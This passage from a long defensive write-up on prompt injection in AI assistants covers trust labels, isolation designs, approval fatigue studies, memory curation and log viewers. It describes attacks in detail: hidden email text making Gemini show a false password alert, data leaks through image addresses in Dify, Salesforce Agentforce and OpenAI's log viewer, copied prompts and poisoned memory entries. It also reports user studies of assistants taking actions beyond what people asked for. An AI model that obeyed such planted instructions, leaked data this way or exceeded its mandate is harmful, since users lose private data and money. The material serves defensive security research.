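A search index can use labels to rank trusted entries higher without excluding the rest. Karunanidhi tested this in Aegis, the open-source memory system from the earlier filter experiment. Aegis scores each entry by how closely it matches the question and adds a bonus if its origin is trusted.

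With the default settings, the bonus made no measurable difference. It could offset a similarity gap of at most 0.175, but the false entries gained 0.32 because their wording resembled the question. In a collection where most untrusted entries were harmless, a larger bonus raised accuracy under attack from 32% to 70%.

The larger bonus for trusted entries failed when the correct answers came from untrusted sources. It was so large that untrusted entries could hardly ever outrank trusted ones. No relevant entry made it through the ranking for any of 120 questions, and accuracy fell to 4%. An office assistant would often have this problem, because the facts about a delivery usually come from the supplier, an untrusted source.

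Karunanidhi concludes that no bonus of this kind works well in both situations, at least with the similarity scores in these tests. Karunanidhi suggests instead limiting how many untrusted entries can appear in the search results, so that a few could always appear without crowding out everything else. Karunanidhi has not built this version, so its performance is unknown.

### Copies and exports without labels

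A label is normally stored beside the value in the controller's database and isn't part of the text. If the employee pastes the market comparison into a document or another assistant, the label isn't copied with it. Labels are also lost inside a company when a developer copies saved replies into a search index without the label column.

The second assistant has neither part of the label. It receives the comparison as the user's own input, so it may trust everything in it, including anything a stranger added through the web search. It also has no record that only finance staff may read the sales figures, so its software has no basis for blocking it from sending them to a supplier.

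Writing "untrusted" or "finance staff only" at the top of the exported text may help a human reader, but software can't rely on it because an attacker could write "trusted" there instead. The receiving system needs to get the label from the system that exported the text, through a channel that an outsider can't alter.

If the label is missing, the cautious choice is to treat the text as untrusted. Xu and colleagues treat a missing source as unknown and a missing confirmation as no confirmation. A company that imported old, unlabelled notes into such a system could still search and read them, but the assistant could not use them to justify making a payment or sending an email.

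Under SPA's rules, an untrusted label on an imported note would be permanent. Louck's design works around this by letting the user approve one action without declaring the stored text trustworthy. For a payment, the approval covers a particular payee and amount and works only once. If a planted instruction changes the bank account after the user has approved the payment, the approval no longer applies.

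## What isolation leaves to the person reading

Even when all the measures described so far work, the system can still show the employee a sentence written by an attacker. Suppose the supplier's email contains a planted instruction, and the summary ends by saying that the supplier has a new bank account. The page runs no script and contacts no outside server, the text has no hidden characters, and the planner never reads it. But an employee who reads the summary may send the next payment to the attacker.

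Escaping protects a browser because a browser can display characters without acting on them. A reader has no similar protection, because they have to understand a summary to use it.

### Believing, acting and carrying back

The simplest harm is that the reader believes a false statement, such as the new bank account or the job site's claim that it had no openings. The reader may also follow a harmful suggestion to click a link, call a phone number, paste a command into a terminal or type in a password. *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information* (2025) reports an experiment with 502 participants in which chatbots designed to extract private details got people to disclose them. An application can check a link before opening it, but it isn't involved when the reader makes a phone call.

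Finally, the reader may give the text back to a model, for example by copying a paragraph from a reply into a new request.

### Why readers trust the assistant's window

In July 2025 TechBriefly (2025) reported a flaw in the email summaries that Google's Gemini writes for Workspace customers. The researcher Marco Figueroa had disclosed it through 0din, Mozilla's reward programme for AI flaws. Invisible text in an email made Gemini add a false warning to its summary that the user's Gmail password had been compromised, with a support number to call. Google said it was strengthening its defences and had seen no evidence of real attacks.

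The email had no attachment, which made it less likely to raise suspicion. Figueroa told TechRepublic (*Hackers Can Hide Malicious Code in Gemini's Email Summaries*) that the victim sees only the fabricated alert and never the instruction behind it. Android Authority thought the reader would probably take the alert for a real warning. That seems right, because the summary showed it under Google's name, in a place where Google might well put a genuine warning. In the inbox, the same words would appear under a stranger's address, which most people have some practice in distrusting.

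Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) add in *Are You Sure?* that people who receive an unexpected email wonder whether it is safe, while people reading the output of an assistant mostly want to know whether it has done the job they gave it.

Li and colleagues tested how often people notice a compromised assistant. They gave 303 participants realistic tasks, such as choosing a job candidate, writing a medical report or booking travel. Each participant did three of the nine tasks, all of which contained an attack. The researchers then asked whether anything had seemed unusual. Among participants who had seen only a general notice at the start, 8.6% answered "yes" or "unsure". Participants rated the medical task as the most serious, at 4.33 out of 5, but noticed only 7.3% of the attacks in it.

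Technical knowledge didn't seem to help. With the same notice, 6.8% of the IT specialists spotted something, compared with 9.6% of the others. Li and colleagues conclude that expertise can make people more susceptible, but this difference is too small to show that.

Readers may not be able to recognise an attack from its wording either. In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), 70 participants rated model-written phishing emails as less suspicious than real phishing emails, and on average slightly less suspicious than harmless ones. The experiment used emails rather than assistants' replies, so it did not measure the added effect of the assistant's name. *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025) comes closer to measuring that effect. It found that summaries stressing an issue's benefits had more influence on people who already trusted AI.

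### Copying and pasting

Willison raised the copy-and-paste objection in the 2023 post that proposed the Dual LLM pattern. If the user is persuaded to copy a displayed summary into the chat box, the planner treats it as a user request, so hiding it from the planner earlier gives no protection.

Copying text from a reply can also leak private data. A reply might contain private information, encoded so the user can't read it, and a persuasive reason to paste it into a stranger's website. Blocking images and links doesn't prevent this, because the user sends the data themselves.

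An attacker can rely on a person to paste malicious instructions into a model. Moia and colleagues list this "copied prompt injection" as a separate threat to chatbots. They rate it medium (6.4 out of 10) on a standard scale for software flaws and high on OWASP's risk scale, though they caution that such scores involve judgement. Rossi, Michel and colleagues (2024), in *An Early Categorization of Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Language Models*, call it a user-driven injection, in which an attacker shares a harmless-looking prompt and unwary people paste it into a model. *Not what you've signed up for* (2023) describes a version in which a website adds instructions to the text that a visitor copies from it.

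Google's help pages also warn that an attacker may share malicious content with a user who then unintentionally refers to it in a prompt. No study seems to have measured how often people do this. Rossi and colleagues chose not to test it, partly because the participants could not have known the purpose of the experiment.

Rossi and colleagues advise users to check that every instruction in a copied prompt makes sense for the task. This is practical for a five-line prompt from a forum but less so for a long report, and it can't reveal invisible characters.

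Willison generally distrusts AI filters for prompt injection but sees a possible exception in using a model to warn users about suspected copy-and-paste attacks. The model could be overcautious, because a false alarm would only produce an unnecessary warning. However, the studies of warnings and approval requests below suggest that unnecessary interruptions also do harm, because people stop reading them.

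### Marking passages and showing addresses

In a system like Willison's, the controller can put a border around the summary and label it as coming from an outside sender's email. The application has to add the border and label itself, because an attacker could write any heading inside the text.

No published user study seems to have tested whether such marks help people notice planted text in an assistant's reply. The nearest evidence is about citations. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) showed people chatbot answers with zero, one or five citations. Citations raised trust even when the researchers had chosen them at random. A label naming the supplier's email might therefore reassure readers even though the developer meant it as a caution.

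Participants who checked the citations trusted the answers less. This doesn't prove that checking lowered their trust, because people who already had doubts may have been more likely to check.

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) gives more direct evidence that checking sources helps. In 11 instances, participants answered correctly even though ChatGPT had given a wrong answer, and in 7 of those they had checked sources. But in 4 of the 30 instances where participants checked sources, they still agreed with a wrong answer. The numbers are small, but they suggest that a mark should make it easy to open the original. In the Gemini case, a user who opened the email would have found no password warning in it. But if the supplier's own email contains the false bank details, opening it will only appear to confirm them.

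Showing a link's full address, as PromptArmor recommends for images, lets readers check it before they click, though they may not recognise encoded data in it. No study seems to have measured how well people judge full addresses in assistants' replies. Willison proposed making links clickable only if they match an approved list of address patterns, which relies less on readers' judgement but stops them from clicking links to other sites, even useful ones.

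### What warnings achieve

Li and colleagues compared the opening notice with two stronger warnings. The percentages show how many participants noticed anything unusual.

| Warning | Noticed something |
|---|---|
| One notice at the start | 8.6% |
| A small reminder beside every reply | 20.0% |
| An alert that stops the task until the user responds | 25.0% |

Even with the interrupting alert, three quarters of people noticed nothing. Just 2.7% of those given the opening notice and 17.2% of those given the alert could say what the attack was. Only 24% of those given the opening notice remembered seeing it.

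The ranking of the three warnings is more reliable than the exact percentages, because the paper gives the group sizes as 101, 103 and 99 in one place and 183, 60 and 60 in another. Every task contained an attack, so the experiment can't show how often the alert would make people doubt a sound reply. The alert was designed to appear when the output was suspicious. A real application would first have to detect suspicious output, and it would show no alert if it missed the attack.

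The alert helped most where participants could easily check the answer. The share who noticed something rose from 9.8% with the opening notice to 50% with the alert in a web search task, and from 6.3% to 40% in a cover letter task. It rose only from 7.9% to 15% in the travel task, where the assistant had inflated one company's price. A person can reread a cover letter in a minute but has to look up fares elsewhere to find a false one.

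Warnings can also backfire. Participants who missed the attack often said they trusted the assistant more after seeing one of the two stronger warnings. One said that the alert "improved my overall sense of safety". These participants seem to have taken the warning as a sign that somebody was looking after security.

A smaller experiment, *I know it's not right, but that's what it said to do* (2025), gave 15 people security advice from both a good chatbot and a manipulated one. The paper recommends interfaces that encourage users to think more critically about what a chatbot does. Its sample can suggest how people reason but is too small to give reliable rates.

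### Approval requests and habit

Many assistants ask for approval before they act, which gives the user a chance to stop a harmful action. Willison predicted in 2023 that this would fail because of "dialog fatigue", as people learned to click OK as fast as possible. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* uses the term "approval fatigue" for the same problem, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

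Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the commands are probably harmless, so that figure alone proves little. Anthropic also commissioned an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, in which one request during a coding session showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it.

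Testers' refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Fatigue is the obvious explanation for the drop, but the testers who reached 50 requests may also have been the ones who clicked fastest. The testers were not working on their own code, so they may have been less careful than usual. Anthropic published these results to explain why it was replacing most requests with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands.

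Accounts from actual use agree with the experiment. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar requests and skipping the review when short of time. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents' handling of files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the request did not make clear what the command would do to the user's files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it lets any code in the script run.

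### Whether fewer requests help

The usual reply is to ask users less often and only about decisions that matter. Anthropic's data offers some support for this, since Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it proposes but only 3% of individual permission requests. A plan is easier to judge than a single command, so people may read it more carefully. But they may also reject a plan because they prefer another approach, so the higher rejection rate is weak evidence that they would notice an attack.

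*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested the idea on 113 people who didn't work in software. Each participant supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the participant had asked for. One group decided whether to approve each action. In the second group, a model allowed some actions and passed the rest to the participant. The third group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

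| Design | Requests per person | Excess actions approved when asked | Excess actions blocked overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 18.0 | 40.3% | 59.6% |
| Model reviews first | 10.0 | 46.1% | 53.9% |
| User sets rules | 10.9 | 66.8% | 39.6% |

Fewer requests did not lead to better decisions in this experiment. Participants in the third group chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which put off most decisions, and then approved two thirds of the excess actions they saw. Like the other groups, they reported feeling in control.

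The approval rates aren't strictly comparable, because people in the third group saw only the actions their own rules sent to them. The excess actions weren't attacks. They included a call to the airport and travel insurance for $12. All 31 people in the third group who were asked about the call approved it. Some participants may have wanted the excess actions, especially in a simulation where the money wasn't real.

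Together, the studies suggest that what a request shows and how easily the user can check it matter more than the number of requests. In the office example, one useful request would come before a payment to a new account. It would show the payee, the amount, the account number and the fact that this number came from an email. The employee could then phone the supplier on a number already on file. No study seems to have tested a request like this during an attack.

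Yan suggests that an application could learn narrower rules from repeated approvals, such as allowing messages to one regular recipient but still asking about new ones. For reversible actions, it could show a short countdown during which the user can cancel.

Anthropic has gone further and taken the user out of most of these decisions. Its automated check became the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans in August 2026, and in October the company announced the same change for most of its Claude apps. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. Even if an automated check stops the assistant from making a payment, an employee who believes the summary can still make it through the bank's website.

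### Asking about a summary the planner hasn't read

Isolation also makes an assistant worse at conversation. Willison acknowledged that the Dual LLM pattern would probably mean "a degraded user experience", and a short exchange shows why.

1. The employee asks for a summary of the supplier's latest email. The screen shows that the pumps will arrive on Tuesday and that the supplier offers a discount for early payment. The planner's copy of the reply contains only the name `$VAR2`.
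2. The employee asks, "Is that discount worth taking?" The planner has no record of a discount, because only the employee has read about it. It can send the question and the email to the quarantined model, and the controller can display the answer as `$VAR3`.
3. The displayed answer says that the discount is 2% for payment within ten days. It doesn't say whether the company can afford to pay early, because the quarantined model has no tools and can't look up the company's cash balance.
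4. The employee says, "Accept it, then." The planner still doesn't know the terms, so it asks the employee to state them.

The second step requires an extra model call, as does every later question about the email. To answer the employee's question fully, the controller could add the cash balance to the quarantined model's prompt. That would put private data in the same prompt as a stranger's text, so the page would have to display the answer without outside links or images.

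At the fourth step, the employee can type "accept 2% for payment within ten days", which gives the planner the terms in a few words that the employee has chosen and understood. Pasting in the whole summary would be quicker, but it would also give the planner any instruction planted there. Because isolation is inconvenient, it encourages users to copy across the text it is meant to keep from the planner. No study seems to have measured how often users of such a system do this, or how many of their follow-up questions fail.

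Some safeguards remove information from the reply. SPA replaces forbidden items with a redaction mark, so the employee can see that something is missing but not whether it mattered. Google's *How Gemini Apps help protect users from malicious content & prompt injection* explains that Gemini may show a security notice and leave suspicious content out of its answer, or be unable to use any of the content. If one of several emails is malicious, Gemini may not summarise any of them. The user is safer from that email but may have to read the others one by one.

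Displaying a summary as plain text removes unsafe links, but it also removes the link to the original email, which may be the reader's easiest way to check the summary. The controller can add its own link to the stored email, outside the untrusted text, so that the reader doesn't have to rely on an address supplied by a stranger.

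## What operators have to curate and maintain

A link from a summary to the original email works only while the operator keeps the email. *Curation* means deciding which stored outputs to keep, show, reuse or delete. The office assistant's operator might delete old delivery dates, merge two notes about the same supplier and remove a note that an attacker planted.

Curating the notes requires reading them. A capable model could sort thousands of them in minutes, but reading them would expose it to any instructions they contain. If the model can also delete notes or change their labels, instructions in a planted note could lead it to mark that note as trusted or delete legitimate ones.

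### Who reads the stored text

Ordinary software can do part of the work without interpreting the text. It can sort notes by label, age or source, and *SPA* also records which request produced each result. These rules need almost no computation, and nothing written in a note can override them. But they can't check whether a note is true, which is why Karunanidhi's filter missed every false entry about things like playlists.

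A model without tools can sort notes by meaning. *PerMIT* (Jiang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes a memory system in which a quarantined model searches the untrusted part of the store. This model gives the main agent opaque references instead of text, and any summary it writes stays untrusted. An operator could have a similar model curate the store by reading one note at a time and choosing from a few answers, such as "keep", "outdated" or "ask a person". A planted note could then cause only its own misfiling.

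A person can check a note against a source outside the store, for instance by phoning the supplier. This takes far more time, and reviewers are prone to approval fatigue.

In PerMIT, untrusted text has to pass a gate before the main agent can read it or use it with a sensitive tool. A person or a model sees the exact text, its source and the user's original instruction, then accepts or rejects the text. Jiang and colleagues compared several kinds of checker on Trojan Hippo, a benchmark in which text planted in memory takes effect in a later session. The table gives the range across four main models. The usefulness score is a harmonic mean of seven abilities, so one weak ability lowers it sharply.

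| Who decides at the gate | Successful attacks | Usefulness score |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody (everything passes) | 0–10% | 86–96% |
| Simulated user who is always right | 0% | 86–96% |
| The main model itself | 0% | 79–90% |
| Qwen 3.5 with 2 billion parameters | 0% | 67–80% |
| Qwen 3.5 with 4 billion parameters | 0% | 50–80% |

The attack figures are weak evidence of how good the checkers are, because at most 10% of attacks succeeded even when everything was approved. Jiang and colleagues also leave open whether an attacker could find text that persuades these checkers. The usefulness scores are more informative. They fell by up to 40 percentage points when a small model's decisions replaced perfect ones. No real people took part, and the perfect user makes better decisions than the testers in Anthropic's experiment, who approved most of the dangerous commands.

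For most stores, it seems sensible to have fixed rules handle the bulk of the items, a model without tools handle those where meaning matters, and people review only the few that could move money or release private data.

### Rules, labels and approved domains

In SPA, the organisation that deploys the assistant also has to set the trust levels, the requirements for each tool and the links between tool names and actual programs. The system assumes that all of these are correct. If an operator labels the description on a bank payment as trusted, strangers can write to the planner. The opposite mistake, such as labelling the company's own supplier register as untrusted, may leave the assistant unable to pay anybody.

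Seip, Markovinović and Hein (2026), in *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use*, measured both kinds of error. Their agent operates a computer through its screen, and software masks the untrusted regions before the screen's contents reach the planner. They count a region as untrusted if anyone other than the site's operator can change what it shows. A model proposes fixed rules for each type of page, using the page's structure but not its text. A later check uses the text too, and can delete rules but not add them.

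Everything on the page stays hidden unless a rule reveals it. The researchers compared this default with the opposite one, used in the untrusted content masking system for web agents, which shows everything unless a rule hides it. They scored both defaults on 115 captured web pages that they had labelled by hand. "Free text" here excludes short values such as prices and dates.

| Default | Model that wrote the rules | Untrusted free text left visible | Trusted content hidden |
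|---|---|---|---|
| Hide | Qwen3.8-27B | 0% | 76.9% |
| Hide | GPT-5.6-Luna | 0% | 56.3% |
| Show | Qwen3.8-27B | 44.1% | 5.2% |
| Show | GPT-5.6-Luna | 36.7% | 4.7% |

Site owners are meant to supply the labels for the masking system, so its rows show how unreliable a model is at writing them, not how well the system would work with good labels. Hiding by default still looks like the better choice for an assistant that can act, because one visible instruction can defeat the whole design, while a hidden button may keep the user from completing one task.

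A correct entry can also become wrong without anyone editing it. In the Salesforce case, the approved domain was harmless until its registration expired, so someone reviewing the list would have found nothing odd. Operators therefore have to check periodically who owns each domain. Noma Security discovered the flaw, and according to ThaiCERT's *ForcedLeak Vulnerability in Salesforce Agentforce Risks CRM Data Exposure via Prompt Injection*, Salesforce learned of it on July 28, 2025, and began enforcing a list of trusted addresses for the agent's output six weeks later, on September 8.

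When a vendor keeps the list of approved domains, its customers may be unable to check it. OpenAI decides which addresses ChatGPT treats as safe to load. Embrace The Red's *Exfiltrating Your ChatGPT Chat History and Memories With Prompt Injection* reports two approved domains where the researcher could read server logs and so could have collected leaked data. The researcher asks OpenAI to publish the list and let business customers' administrators manage it.

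Dify, an open-source platform for building model applications, left it to customers to restrict where its chat page could load images from. By default, the page set no Content Security Policy (CSP) for images. In December 2025, veganmosfet's *Data Exfiltration via Image Rendering in RAG Chatbot Frontend* described a chatbot built from a Dify template to answer questions from two PDF files, one of which contained hidden instructions. When a user asked about a certain topic, the chatbot retrieved that file and wrote an image address containing the user's name. With no CSP to block the request, the page loaded the image from an outside server.

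Dify's *Third-Party Integrations* explains that a deployer can turn on a CSP with one line in a settings file, which lists every domain the application uses, including those for analytics. But the instructions present the CSP as protection against XSS and don't mention leaks through images, so a deployer whose chatbot only answers questions from PDFs could reasonably decide that it doesn't need one. Dify can't write the whole list because the deployer knows best which domains the application needs. It could still block outside images until the deployer lists their domains. If the deployer missed one, its images wouldn't load, and someone would notice and report the problem.

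### Raising an item's trust

Strict labels stop an assistant from completing many ordinary tasks, as SPA's completion rates showed, so operators need a way to endorse items. The systems differ in who may endorse an item and on what evidence.

In PerMIT, whoever decides at the gate endorses an exact text for one named tool, and the system signs and logs the decision. Jiang and colleagues proved that every value reaching a sensitive tool was either typed by the user or endorsed for that tool, and a computer checked the core of the proof. The proof doesn't cover whether an endorsement was wise.

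PerMIT's endorsements also don't expire, and they aren't tied to a purpose or to the other values in the call. If an employee confirms a supplier's account number for a small payment, the assistant can use it for a large one later without asking again. Louck's single-use approvals, each for one payee and one amount, are safer for payments, but PerMIT's endorsements are more convenient for values such as a colleague's email address.

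Seip and colleagues object to letting a model judge a value by reading it, because the value can contain text that persuades the model to accept it. Suppose a user asks for a Python package that prints coloured text, and a forum post names `termcolor`. An attacker could replace that name with a string that includes a claim to be the right package. In their design, a component works out what to expect without seeing the forum's answer, for instance from the planner's own knowledge or the user's contact book. Ordinary software then compares the two. An attacker can make the comparison fail but can't get a value of their choosing through it.

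This is a good objection to PerMIT's model checkers, which do read the text they judge. But the independent check works only if a second source exists. Seip and colleagues give the example of buying a laptop that meets some condition, when the seller's page is the only place to check it. Their agent resisted every attack in 185 adversarial tasks, but it completed only about half of the harmless tasks in one web benchmark, compared with about 91% for an unprotected agent. They also had to accept GitHub as a reference source, although strangers can write there, because some tasks were impossible without it.

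An attacker might instead try to influence the decision to endorse a value. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), which defines a small formal language for agents, blocks this by keeping the value untrusted if untrusted data determined whether the endorsement ran. In this language, endorsing a value also never makes it less confidential, so a private sales figure stays private after it is verified.

Sometimes the operator can avoid endorsing untrusted data. In *Trident* (2026), the rule for a payment tool accepts an untrusted amount from an invoice only under a cap, which limits the loss if the amount is false. The amount keeps its untrusted label everywhere else, and the account balance becomes untrusted too, because it now depends on the invoice.

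### Sharing the checking among users

In a large company, hundreds of employees may check the same note. PerMIT lets them pool their decisions. Once enough users have endorsed a shared entry for a tool, others can use it with that tool without checking it themselves.

Suppose promotion takes *N* endorsements, an attacker controls *f* of the users, and each honest reviewer catches a poisoned entry with a probability of at least *q*, whatever the earlier reviewers decided. The attacker then needs at least *N* − *f* honest reviewers to miss it, and the chance of that is at most

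(1 − *q*)^(*N* − *f*)

With *q* = 0.8, *N* = 10 and *f* = 3, this is 0.2⁷, or about 1 in 78,000.

A poisoned entry can also get through after a dispute. When a reviewer rejects an entry, PerMIT freezes its promotion and asks the next 31 eligible users who want it to accept or reject it. Twenty acceptances clear the entry and 12 rejections remove it. Requiring more endorsements for promotion doesn't make this panel more accurate, so beyond some point only better reviewers reduce the risk. Under their illustrative assumptions, Jiang and colleagues calculate that the combined risk from both routes is at most 0.9% per attempt.

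In a simulated community of 120 users, pooling cut the number of approvals each user needed by 38%. The researchers also ran communities of up to 90 AI agents, and none of 12 planted entries gained shared trust. But 12 entries is a small sample, and one model family did all the reviewing in each community. The researchers' simulations show that the risk rises when reviewers make the same mistakes, which copies of one model are likely to do.

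Jiang and colleagues warn that a shared store can fill up with redundant or inaccurate knowledge, so someone has to prune it.

### Removing a poisoned item

Fixing a flaw doesn't remove what an attacker has already stored. In the Salesforce case, the planted instructions came in through a public web form and were stored among the customer records. Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Vulnerability in Salesforce AgentForce Exposed* advises customers to install the fix and search existing records for submissions with unusual instructions. Otherwise, a planted record could still mislead an employee or reach another assistant that lacks the fix.

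The copies are harder to find. Suppose the office assistant saved a note about the supplier's new bank account, then used the note in a monthly report and a draft payment. Searching for the account number would find the draft payment but miss a sentence in the report such as "The supplier has changed banks."

In *Trident*, every value derived from another inherits its dependencies, and so does anything a tool changes using that value. Trident uses these records to control what the planner may learn, but an operator with similar records could trace everything derived from a false note. The list may be very long, because if the note was in a prompt, every reply to that prompt counts as derived from it, even a reply unrelated to the note. The operator can delete everything on the list and lose good work, or pay someone to review it. Neither option recalls emails already sent or finds text that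 someone pasted into another system without its label.

If a single complaint could remove a shared entry, an attacker could delete good entries by complaining about them, so PerMIT refers disputes to a panel. Disputed entries remain available to anyone who personally confirms them. This is reasonable for a doubtful tip about software, but too lenient for a bank account known to be false.

Deletion also destroys evidence. Investigators need the original text to recognise its copies and work out what the assistant did with it, and they need the approval log to see who accepted it. An operator can remove the item from searches and future prompts immediately while keeping a copy that only investigators can open. That copy may contain customers' private data, so keeping it forever creates a privacy risk.

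### Log viewers are sinks too

OWASP advises operators to log and monitor model output for signs of attack. The page that displays those logs can run code or load images, just as a chat page can.

PromptArmor's *OpenAI API Logs* describes how OpenAI's log viewer leaked customer data from a reply that the application had withheld. The researchers built a mock tool for checking the identities of bank customers. One of its six data sources contained planted text from the internet, which made the model write an image address containing the customer's details. A second model flagged the reply, and the application never displayed it. When a developer opened the flagged conversation in the log viewer, the viewer formatted the reply and loaded the image, which sent out the customer's passport and financial information.

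Here the defence drew the developer's attention to the dangerous reply. This can also happen without a second model. If an application strips the image, the user may see a strangely empty answer and click "thumbs down", which sends the conversation for review. PromptArmor found the same fault in several of OpenAI's preview pages for testing new applications.

PromptArmor reported the flaw on November 17, 2025, through Bugcrowd, a company that screens such reports for OpenAI. The report was closed as "not applicable" on December 4. After PromptArmor published its findings, OpenAI said it had not seen the original report and confirmed the flaw. It reopened the report on January 22, 2026, and indicated that a fix was under way.

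Flowise, another tool for building model applications, had two flaws of this type. According to GitLab's *CVE-2025-50538* (2025), a user could put a script in a chat message, and it ran when an administrator clicked "View Messages". The script could steal login details from the administrator's browser. This flaw affects versions before 3.0.5, according to GitLab's *GHSA-7rgr-72hp-9wp3* (2025). GitLab's *CVE-2025-29192* (2025) reports that the chat log also allowed form tags, which could help an attacker collect credentials. An administrator's account is usually more useful to an attacker than a chat user's, so the pages where administrators read messages need at least as much care as the chat itself.

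Related tools have had similar faults with text that no model wrote. GitLab's *CVE-2026-33865* (2026) reports that MLflow, which developers use to track models, ran code from an uploaded model file when another user viewed it. Grafana (2026) disclosed that its monitoring software could display error details as live HTML.

A log tool can display text safely and still be open to other attacks. Miggo Security's *Hack the AI Brain Uncovering an Account Takeover Vulnerability in LangSmith* describes a flaw in LangSmith, a service for monitoring model applications, that could let an attacker take over a developer's account if the developer visited a malicious site. LangChain, LangSmith's maker, fixed its cloud service by December 15, 2025, and released a patch for customers' servers on December 20. LangSmith handles nearly a billion events a day, so a stolen account could expose many conversations.

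A log viewer can safely show each reply as plain text, with control codes as visible symbols. Reviewers lose little, because they usually need to see what the model wrote, including the address of an image. A developer who can't change a vendor's viewer can have the application save its own copies of flagged replies and open the copies as plain text.

### Training and test data

Saved conversations are also convenient for training and testing models. If the labels are still attached, software can leave out every untrusted item before training. It's worth doing this first because removing a poisoned note's influence from a trained model is harder than deleting the note from a store. For an office assistant, though, the rule would exclude nearly every conversation about a supplier's email, and handling such email is much of the assistant's job. The operator would then have to endorse some of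 those conversations or train on a rather unrepresentative set.

Operators need poisoned text to test whether a defence stops attacks, and they have to keep that text inside the test. Seip and colleagues ran their attacks on private copies of websites and reset everything between runs, so an instruction planted in one run couldn't affect the next. They also used invented credentials and sent the "stolen" data only to their own servers. Operators who test on saved customer conversations need to remove real names first, or a successful test attack could leak them.
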